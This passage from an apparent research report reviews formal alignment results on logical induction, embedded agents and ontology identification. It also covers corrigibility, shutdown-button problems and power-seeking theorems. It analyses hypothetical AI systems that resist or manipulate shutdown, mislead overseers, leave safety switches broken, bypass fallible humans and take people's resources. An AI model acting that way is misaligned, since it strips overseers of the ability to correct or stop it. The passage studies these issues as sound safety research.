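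The third part sets prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. Suppose there is one sentence, and the firm buys 0.7 − p shares at price p, selling if the number is negative. The algorithm sets the price at 70 cents, where the firm doesn't trade. If the firm buys 1.2 − p shares instead, it buys at every possible price, so the algorithm sets the price at $1. The firm buys 0.2 shares, which can never be worth more than it paid.

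With many sentences, the demand for one can depend on the prices of the others, but suitable prices still exist. Suppose a rule raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. Because the firm's trades change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade in a given sentence, buys at $1 or sells at $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the firm makes at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, which adds up to at most $1 over all days. The firm therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

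Continuity also handles paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise would profit at any price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between.

### What follows from the criterion

In a shorter version, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that people have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed logical inductors to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow. Many of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed. The main guarantees include these:

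- **Consistency in the limit.** Every price converges, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.
- **Learning ahead of proof.** Suppose an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems whose proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on. The price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches $1, long before its proof arrives.
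- **Sensible ignorance.** If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.
- **Self-trust.** Roughly, if the market learned that its later price for a sentence would be above 95 cents, its price now would be at least about 95 cents.

This answer comes closer than any other on the agenda to passing the mathematical half of Wentworth's test for a True Name, which is to prove that a definition implies the other properties people expect. But it is mixed evidence that the concept was clear beforehand, because much of the clarity came from formalizing it. People already agreed about examples such as the digits of π and had a long list of properties they wanted. They didn't know whether one computable method could have them all, and some earlier proposals had turned out to be uncomputable.

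### What logical induction leaves out

The guarantees mostly describe what happens eventually and give little information about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor, no computer program can take every provable sentence and every price below $1 and calculate a day after which the sentence's price will stay above that level. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible. This limit matters for alignment because someone deciding whether to trust an AI system needs to know how well it reasons now.

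The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it finds prices by brute-force search. Its inventors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". There is no obvious way to focus it on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

Logical induction also lacks a satisfactory account of counterfactuals. In 1993 a mathematician could have discussed what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. The theorem was proved in 1994, and in standard logic a false assumption of this kind implies everything, including 1 = 2. A logical inductor's price for the theorem being false goes to zero, and its prices conditional on that falsehood are not guaranteed to be reasonable. A deterministic agent choosing among three actions faces the same difficulty, because it has to consider what would happen if it took each one,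 although logic rules out two of them.

The 2016 paper lists counterfactuals, efficiency, choosing what to think about and making proper use of old evidence as further desiderata that remain open. The shorter version lists only the twelve that logical inductors satisfy. It had limited space and still called the solution partial, but a reader who counted successes on its list would find twelve out of twelve. Garrabrant still treated the subject as open in 2019, when *Embedded Agency*, which he wrote with Demski, included logical uncertainty among its open problems.

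### Agents inside their environment

The same overview included naturalized induction, the first problem on the 2014 agenda. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, is an ideal agent that uses similar weights to choose actions that earn the most reward. Both assume the agent is outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. Soares and Fallenstein asked which environments contain a given agent, how to weight those environments by simplicity, and how to score the agent.

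The most direct repair is to use Solomonoff's method to predict the agent's actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this can fail even in an environment that just returns each action as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability the method assigns to the correct rewards falls to zero. But an adversary has to choose those actions, so nobody knows whether the method would also fail for an agent that chooses its own. A standard adjustment to the probabilities prevents the failure in deterministic environments.

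In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is only some of the bits in the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures all the problems of being embedded, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little, which is another example of Carnap's trade-off between similarity and fruitfulness.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach from MIRI that uses reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Ordinary AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so it can't be part of one. With a reflective oracle, the agent and its possible environments are at the same level of computability. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would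 treat improvements to itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work and probably comes closest to solving naturalized induction. Each of its agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. It considers all computable universes and gives more weight to simpler ones, which answers the agenda's questions about environments and simplicity fairly directly. But this is still an idealized theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues rewards it receives as input. Soares and Fallenstein had wanted to score agents by what happens in the world, because an agent scored on its inputs may do well by seizing control of them.

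The theory also bears on the agenda's questions about decisions. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Causal decision theory holds the other player's choice fixed, so it recommends defecting even against an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. For such an agent, if the other player makes the same choice 98 percent of the time, cooperating has an expected score of 0.98 × 3 = 2.94, and defecting has an expected score of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08.

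Soares and Fallenstein had asked about this case, a copy that behaves identically only 98 percent of the time. But they wanted a theory of what would happen if an algorithm did something it does not in fact do. Evidential reasoning gets a sensible answer here without such a theory, so it mostly avoids the problem rather than solving it.

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) also formalizes embedded agents, but defines them differently. It treats the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent, and describes the agent's abilities by the length of the shortest program that would reproduce its behaviour. The two papers appeared a month apart.

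### Finding a concept in someone else's model

Suppose people want an AI system to produce diamond, which they define by how its atoms are arranged. If the system's model of the world contains quantum fields and no atoms, it isn't obvious what in the model counts as diamond. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem ontology identification. They asked how to find a goal's concepts in a world model, and which kinds of model make this possible.

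Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answer part of the second question. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables but may explain them with different hidden variables. Their theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses. It assumes that the observables are independent given the value of either agent's variable.

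Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her variable is also redundant, meaning that either observable alone determines it. The variable is then a natural latent. Redundancy is necessary because Bob can use either observable as his hidden variable, and Alice's variable must be a function of whatever he picks.

The temperature of a gas is a good approximate example. Measuring any moderately large region reveals it, and once it is known, the detailed states of distant regions are nearly independent. The theorems also allow approximation. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and repeats the experiment. Knowing one batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority result in the other. Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's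 result.

But natural latents don't always exist. Suppose two neighbours make the same choice about carrying an umbrella on 90 percent of days, though every combination of choices sometimes occurs. Anything you can work out with certainty from either neighbour's choice alone must then be the same every day, and a constant can't explain why their choices are correlated. The theorem is a real advance on whether translation is possible, but it helps much less with how to do it. It doesn't show that diamond or human flourishing is a natural latent, or how to find one inside a trained AI system.

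Another recent formalization, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), sets this difficulty aside. It addresses the problem that Alice works on in Wentworth's story about the field. It defines an honest answer as one that gives the value the AI system considers most probable. Suppose engineers train a system to say whether code is correct, and their feedback is always right during training. The system might learn to report what it believes about the code, or to predict what an engineer would say. Both kinds of system score perfectly in training, but they give different answers about code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that a training method may produce the kind that predicts the engineer if it doesn't favor some perfectly scoring systems over others.

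Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. They acknowledge that this excludes mismatched ontologies, but note that without the assumption it may be hard even to define the problem. This would be a serious case of substitution in a positive result, but it matters less in an impossibility theorem. If a method can't guarantee honesty when the developers and the system share the same concepts, it can't guarantee honesty in general.

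The paper by Friedl and colleagues also helps with a problem the agenda listed under value specification. Soares and Fallenstein imagined training a system on examples of happy people, and worried that it might learn to value simple robots that look happy. They wanted a way to identify what the training data leaves open. Friedl and colleagues define training as ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both goals in every training situation. This definition makes the worry precise, but it doesn't provide a method for finding the ambiguities.

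### The whole list

Vingean reflection, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. An agent that designs a smarter successor can't check everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It might instead argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way. But results by Kurt Gödel and others show that a formal system strong enough for arithmetic is inconsistent if it can prove its own reasoning sound. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. Logical inductors avoid it by trusting their later prices only approximately, but the theorem covers later states of the same inductor, not successors with other designs.

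The grades in the table are interpretations made for this report. "Answered" means that a definition or theorem answers the question as stated in the agenda, even if only for an idealized reasoner. "At least partial" and "ungraded" mean that later work may have gone further than the table records. For ungraded problems, the table gives only the starting point that Soares and Fallenstein described.

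| Topic | Technical problem | Best formal answer found | What it leaves out | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Naturalized induction: learning about a world that contains the learner | Simplicity weighting over universes that include the agent (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) | Limited computing power; scoring by effects on the world | Partial; borderline answered |
| | Ontology identification: finding a goal's concepts in a world model | Natural latents (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) | Finding them in a real system; cases where none exists | Partial |
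| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals: identifying the best available action | Evidential reasoning by embedded agents (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) | What would happen if the agent acted otherwise | At least partial; borderline |
| | Logical counterfactuals: what other algorithms would do if this one differed | Programs that cooperate after proving facts about each other's code (2014) | Anything beyond such games | At least partial; borderline |
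| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities: approximating consistent probabilities | Logical induction (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) | Guarantees for a given day; practical computation | Answered |
| | Logical priors: choosing probabilities to approximate | The limiting prices of a logical inductor (2016) | Speed of convergence; agreement on what is satisfactory | Answered; borderline |
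| Vingean reflection | Reasoning about smarter agents | Self-trust theorem for logical inductors (2016) | Successors with other designs, and their actions | At least partial; borderline |
| | Löbian obstacle: trusting similar reasoners without paradox | Partial solutions in toy models (2014) | Realistic agents | At least partial |
| Error-tolerant design | Corrigibility: reasoning as if one may be flawed | Work on a toy shutdown problem (2015) | The general concept | Ungraded |
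| | Utility indifference: switching goals on demand without an incentive to cause or prevent the switch | Stuart Armstrong's technique (2015) | A fully satisfactory solution | At least partial |
| | Domesticity: having a low impact | None on the agenda | The whole problem | Ungraded |
| Value specification | Multi-level world-models: building them from sense data | None on the agenda | The whole problem | Ungraded |
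| | Ambiguity identification: finding what training data leaves open | Definition of ambiguous training (Friedl and colleagues, 2026) | A method for finding ambiguities | At least partial; borderline |
| | Operator modelling: extracting a person's preferences | Inverse reinforcement learning (2000) | Accurate models of people as part of the world | Ungraded |
| | Normative uncertainty (philosophical) | None on the agenda | The whole problem | Ungraded |

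Tractability seems to have made a difference even among problems that had all passed as tractable, which is roughly what we would expect if the selection argument is right. Logical uncertainty had agreed examples, decades of earlier work and the mature fields of probability and logic to draw on, and it received a strong answer within two years. Naturalized induction and ontology identification had less to build on, and their best answers came more than a decade after the agenda and are still partial.

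The better answers also solve somewhat easier versions of the problems. Logical induction allows unlimited time to converge, the theory of embedded agents allows unlimited computing power, and natural latents require two agents to agree in their predictions. The papers state these assumptions openly, so a careful reader would not mistake the results for complete solutions, but someone who only counted theorems might.

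The comparison between the agenda's three challenges is less reliable. The strongest grades are all in reliable agent design, as expected if tractability determines what succeeds, but four of the six technical problems in the other two challenges have no grade. Those two challenges also received attention. In a follow-up agenda, Taylor and colleagues (2016) organized eight research areas around value specification and error tolerance, and noted that many already interested the wider machine learning community. Progress on these challenges may consist of training methods and experiments, which a table of formal answers would not include.

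We also can't tell from a single agenda whether logical uncertainty went well because it was easier or because MIRI's researchers spent more time on it. The list doesn't record how many people worked on each problem or for how long. The fourteen problems also aren't independent. Several depend on logical uncertainty, so a success there could improve their grades too.

The list also omits anything Soares and Fallenstein could not, or chose not to, state as a technical problem. They name manipulation and deception as dangers, but no entry asks for a definition of either, so formal answers to all fourteen problems would still have left both concepts undefined. They preferred to remove the incentive to manipulate, because an agent penalized for manipulation might find ways around the technical definition.

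## How corrigibility was narrowed to a shutdown problem

Programmers who make a mistake in an AI system's goals will want to fix it later. A capable system has a reason to stop them, because a version of it with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. A corrigible system cooperates with correction anyway. MIRI's 2014 agenda described such a system as reasoning as if it may be flawed, but most of the mathematics since then concerns the narrower question of whether a system will let people switch it off.

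### The informal concept

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, required at least four things of a corrigible system:

- Correction: it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- Honesty: it does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- Repair: it tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
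- Inheritance: it preserves their ability to correct it as it modifies itself, and any agents it builds are corrigible too.

Each requirement protects the others. An AI system that runs a factory and always shuts down on request would still give little protection if it hid the faults that would prompt a request, ignored a broken shutdown button, or handed its work to a second system that has no button.

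Soares and colleagues thought that making a system uncertain about its goals would not be enough. They imagined a system that tries to maximize people's internal satisfaction, and programmers who expect to correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. The system might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist any attempt to turn it off to stop it from drugging them. Ideally, they wanted a system that understands that it may be flawed, but they were "not even close" to formalizing that.

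### Five desiderata for a button

They turned instead to an agent with a shutdown button. Shutting a system down is a crude form of correction, and almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid it, so they thought this case showed the problems of corrigibility "in miniature". In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which they did and acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal goals, possibly with mistakes, and U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function that meets five desiderata:

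1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. It builds other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

This list is much narrower than the informal concept. It covers turning the agent off but not altering it. It addresses deception only as a way of influencing the button, and no desideratum requires the agent to repair or report a broken button. The list keeps the inheritance requirement, but only for shutdown.

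### Paying the agent to be indifferent

The main proposal they examined came from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system that turns against people. The system has a reason to seize the detonator, unless it somehow doesn't care whether the person uses it. Soares and colleagues produced this indifference by compensating the agent for shutdown. If its first action is a, its utility is

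U = U_N if nobody presses the button,
U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

with the correction

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

Here E stands for the average the agent expects, given the action and what happens to the button.

Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to an agent and shutdown is worth 2. If the agent sees a 50 percent chance of shutdown, it expects 6 and could gain 4 by blocking the shutdown button. Adding a correction of 10 − 2 = 8 to the value of shutdown makes the agent expect 10 whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by blocking or pressing it. A correction of 20 would make shutdown worth 22, and the agent might then do something harmful just to make the programmers press the button.

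But an agent that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to keep it working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Normal operation is worth 10 if the machines ignore the button and 9.99 if they obey it. Machines that ignore the button will keep running after someone presses it, an outcome worth −1,000 under U_S. The correction then rises to 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which brings the total back to 10. The agent therefore expects 10 from machines that ignore the button and 9.99 from machines that obey it, so it doesn't make them obey. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the difference in normal operation and however bad the failure.

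The fourth desideratum therefore fails completely. This failure is significant because one aim of the approach is an agent that wants to preserve its switch, according to *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it leads agents to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

The second and third desiderata fail less obviously. The agent's utility depends only on what it expects in the cases where nobody presses the button, and it can influence which cases those are. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility rises to 10, even though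 the coin is still fair. For the same reason, the agent would dismantle an arm that pressed the button after heads.

Soares and colleagues had proved that the agent never gives up normal utility to change the chance of shutdown. They had used such sacrifices as a stand-in for manipulation, while warning that a sacrifice was neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. The theorem doesn't rule out building the arm, for example, because doing so sacrifices nothing by the agent's own reckoning.

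They concluded that the formula met the first desideratum, and the fifth only in an undesirable way, because the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. The attempt also showed that the informal concept was unclear. It did not specify how many resources an agent should devote to keeping its button working, and an agent that does whatever it takes may waste enormous resources checking the button repeatedly. It also did not specify what counts as shutting down halfway through a construction project, when stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

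### A robot that defers because it is unsure

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) tries to give a robot a positive reason to allow shutdown. The robot wants what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot estimates that a plan has a 90 percent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 10 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting without permission is worth 9 − 1 = 8 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly would stop the plan only if it was bad, so the robot does best by letting the human decide, which is worth 9 on average.

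The robot's incentive to defer depends on the human's judgment. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models human irrationality with a probability p that the human chooses the better option. In the same example, deferring is worth 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, which is less than the 8 from acting without deferring whenever p is below 0.9. The robot would therefore bypass a human who was right 85 percent of the time. It also has no positive reason to defer if it is certain that the plan is good.

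Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the theory of robots that learn a human's goals while helping to achieve them. Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that such a robot can lose its incentive to obey if its programmers have made a mistake in its model of what people value. The objection is serious because programmers' mistakes are the main reason for wanting corrigibility. The system that drugs people has the same flaw, since it is uncertain only about what its programmers thought to leave open. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have disagreed about whether a robot's ability to overrule a fallible human is desirable or a defect.

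The game keeps even less of the original concept than the five desiderata do. It treats every way of preventing shutdown, from cutting a wire to lying, as the same move, so it doesn't model honesty separately. It also omits cases where the robot finds its switch broken or builds another robot. But *The Off-Switch Game* claims only to capture the essence of one actor letting another switch it off, and that claim is fair. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a human who sends the robot examples of past choices, some of them mistaken. It models human error more fully, but its subject is just as narrow.

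### Agents that do not compare long and short lives

The 2015 results concerned agents that maximize expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked how general the difficulty is and proved three theorems from weaker conditions. One of these conditions is transitivity, which means that an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.

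Under the first theorem, an agent that prefers to stay on will try to stop people from pressing the button, and an agent that prefers to be off will try to get it pressed. One condition is that, consequences aside, the agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button.

The second theorem implies that useful agents will usually have a preference about being shut down. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between zero and five in either a short life or a long one. There are then 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between four facts in a short life and four in a long one, it must prefer five facts in a long life to four in a short one. Thornley shows that the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

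The third theorem is about patience. An agent patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 later will also give up 50 now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown, but patience is also a large part of what makes an agent useful.

The last two theorems assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still have none after the Paris employer offers another €100 a year, even though they would always take more money for the same job. Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths.

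Wentworth and Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences would follow strategies that are worse than some alternative in every case. Sami Petersen disputes this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, with theorems about when these agents can avoid such strategies.

Researchers have also tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button makes the game longer. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to score almost perfectly on two measures, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to end up with each possible game length. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths the agent chooses.

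Thorstad objects that this can make an agent much less productive. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that chooses each length half the time and collects every available coin scores perfectly on both measures but averages 50.5 coins, while an agent that always extends the game gets 100. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Some of the loss is intentional, because the training is meant to stop an agent from extending its life to get more coins.

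Thorstad also doubts that the first theorem shows agents would resist a request to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, but still drop it when its owner asks. An agent that respected human preferences might behave similarly, and might take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. This is a good reply for agents that already care what people want, but corrigibility matters most for agents whose goals have gone wrong, and they may not care.

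Thornley considers training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but doubts that anyone could be sure the dislike was general enough, partly because there seems to be "no simple formula" for deciding whether an action counts as button manipulation. An agent could block the button, make threats, build a decoy or give misleading arguments. A lack of preference between lives of different lengths is much easier to define. Choosing this condition partly for its tractability is sensible if it keeps agents from resisting shutdown.

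### Provable corrigibility

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a design that satisfies all five desiderata for the shutdown button. The paper's first definition, headed "Corrigibility" and described as a paraphrase of Soares and colleagues, is the list of those desiderata. The four requirements that Soares and colleagues used to define corrigibility do not appear. Nayebi's results therefore cover only part of what Soares and colleagues meant by the term.

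Nayebi gives the agent five scores in order of priority: waiting for human approval, leaving access to the off switch unchanged, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. Unequal weights enforce the order. Suppose truth has a weight of 4, side effects 3 and the task 1, and the task score runs from −1 to 1. A lie lowers the truth score from 1 to −1, which takes 8 points off the weighted total. The agent could gain at most 3 points on side effects and 2 on the task, so lying to do the task better always lowers its total.

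For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. The model's rules guarantee that the agent stops when the human chooses "off". Another theorem covers a series of decisions and limits the probability of a violation when the agent has learned its scores slightly wrong.

The theorem for many decisions covers only extremely impatient agents. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, so that a reward one step later is worth γ times as much. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the largest possible task score. One of these margins is at most the fourth-largest weight, which is less than M/4. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/4, which means γ must be below 1/9. The guarantee therefore applies only to agents that value a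 reward one step later at less than a ninth of an immediate one. Thornley's third theorem led to a similar conflict between patience and safety.

The truth score restores only part of the honesty requirement. It checks whether each statement is literally true, so an agent can still mislead people with carefully chosen facts. It also gives full marks for saying nothing, so an agent that notices an off switch is broken but doesn't report it loses no points.

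The score for the off switch is worse because it penalizes an agent for repairing the switch, and Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible systems to repair their safety measures. The score equals minus the absolute change in the probability that the switch works. An agent therefore scores −1 whether it breaks a working switch, which changes the probability from 1 to 0, or repairs a broken one, which changes it from 0 to 1.

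Inheritance holds because Nayebi defines agent creation so that every new agent receives the same five scores. The requirement is therefore part of the design rather than something the agent works out for itself. Inheritance no longer holds if an attacker changes the scores. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every altered agent, whether it will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

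| Formal version | Correction | Honesty | Repair | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, five desiderata | Shutdown only | Only as it affects the button | Not required | Required, but their formula fails |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | Shutdown only | Not separate from other interference | Absent | Absent |
| Thornley | Shutdown only | Only as it affects the button | Absent | Absent |
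| Nayebi | Shutdown and approval of actions | Literal truth | Penalized | Built into the act of creating agents |

Other recent work has narrowed the shutdown problem itself. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) gives up the third desideratum and proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down, so that a system able to escape control would use that ability to switch itself off. Such an agent might threaten people to make them press the button, a danger the paper describes as manageable. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) develops a similar idea.

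*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the ban on causing shutdown. It treats the problem as a special case of a robot learning what a human wants, and separates the robot's preferences about shutdown from its other preferences. But its solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the change to a safe state, so the question about the half-finished building remains open.

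### Substitution or decomposition

Researchers can legitimately study one part of a problem without substituting it for the whole, if they say what they have left out and later readers remember it.

Soares and colleagues clearly said what they had left out. They stressed that they did not expect to attach buttons to real agents, called the shutdown problem a "small subset" of corrigibility, and reported that they had not solved even that. Thornley is nearly as careful. A footnote explains that corrigibility also requires an agent to let people modify it, repair the button, and keep doing both as it builds new agents. But this list of differences omits honesty, one of the four requirements.

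Later readers vary in how they treat the original concept. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes the five desiderata as requirements for an agent with a shutdown button, and reports that the fourth remained unmet. Thorstad quotes all four parts of the informal concept and sets aside honesty, repair and inheritance. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* mentions that a system should presumably shut down its tools and "children" too, but treats this as "flavor text". It acknowledges the omission, but dismisses in passing the requirement that utility indifference had failed to meet.

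Three other works keep correction in their definitions but omit honesty, repair and inheritance without comment. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* introduces corrigibility as a response to agents that resist shutdown and modification. *Absolutist AI* (2023) defines it as allowing creators to intervene, and describes the standard approaches entirely in terms of a shutdown button. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) defines it as "the property of accepting correction and shutdown".

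The narrower meaning has also reached legal writing. *The Law of Stop* (2026) takes "the corrigibility results" to show that nothing inside an agent can guarantee it will stop, and recommends permissions and outside controls that do not need the agent's cooperation. The recommendation may be good policy, but the results do not show that such a guarantee is impossible. Soares and colleagues showed that particular utility functions fail, and Thornley showed that agents meeting certain conditions will often interfere with the shutdown button.

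The early work openly treated shutdown as one part of corrigibility, but some later papers have substituted that part for the whole. A few citations can't show how common this is, but Nayebi's definition shows that it can happen in technical work that cites the original paper directly.

How much harm this narrowing does depends on the kind of result. A corrigible agent has to allow shutdown, so any design that fails on shutdown also fails on corrigibility. The 2015 failures and most of Thornley's theorems are of this kind, so the narrowing does them little harm. But a proof that an agent does allow shutdown doesn't show that the agent is corrigible, because it might still mislead its overseers or leave a safety measure broken. Forgetting the other requirements therefore became much more harmful once researchers started to prove that their agents were corrigible.

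The history also fits the selection argument fairly well. A button press is a definite event that theorists can put into a formula, and expected utility theory could already handle it. Manipulation, which still has no accepted definition, had neither advantage. But shutdown was also a reasonable place to start, since people may need it most urgently when a system goes wrong. Splitting corrigibility into parts helps only if someone eventually works on the other parts. Repair is still missing from all four formal versions in the table, though it looks easier to define than manipulation.

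## What theorems on power-seeking and proxy goals assume

Comparing the four requirements for corrigibility with the list for a shutdown button shows what is missing. A substitution is harder to notice when the concept keeps its name and a theorem's assumptions simplify it. Theorists have proved results of this kind about two worries: that almost any goal gives a capable AI system a reason to seek power, and that a system will do harm by maximizing an imperfect measure of what people want.

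### The informal claim about power

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", such as preserving themselves and gathering resources, unless someone counteracted these drives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One of Bostrom's imaginary AI systems wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. It need not value its own survival, but it will count more sand if nobody switches it off.

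The claim that agents will pursue power because it is useful to them needs an argument. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

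### Taking resources from people

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, gave an early mathematical model that divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates resources to the regions and acts in each one, and its total utility is the sum of the utilities from each region. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns all the resources it uses in a region and produces some extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually generate more energy than it took to build them.

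Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and taking resources from it would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could otherwise. Every optimal strategy then takes resources from the region. An agent that does care about the region will still take its resources if the utility gained elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state can change the agent's utility.

They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, or gain one unit by permanently scrambling a 1. Suppose it values each 1 in the region where people live at 1 point and each 1 elsewhere at 3 points. If it scrambles a 1 in the human region and uses the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere, it loses 1 point and gains 3, so it scrambles the 1s in the human region for energy.

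Thorstad objects that the designers could choose the weights. If they valued the human region at 3 points and the others at 1, the agent would move resources towards people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had argued that a high weight would not make the region safe, because the agent would fill it with 1s whether or not its inhabitants wanted them. This worry is reasonable, but it depends on their theorems' assumption that the agent's preferences for the region differ from people's.

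In the model, a powerful AI system that is indifferent to people has reason to take their resources whenever doing so serves its goals. This is a good answer to some writers' suggestion that such a system would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admitted that the theorems would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious, and concluded that Omohundro and Bostrom were right "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality".

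### Power as average success

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a conference in 2021. Some researchers had suggested that fears of power-seeking AI merely projected human instincts onto machines, and Turner and colleagues wanted to settle the question. They dropped the assumption that utility depends on resources and used a more general model, the Markov decision process.

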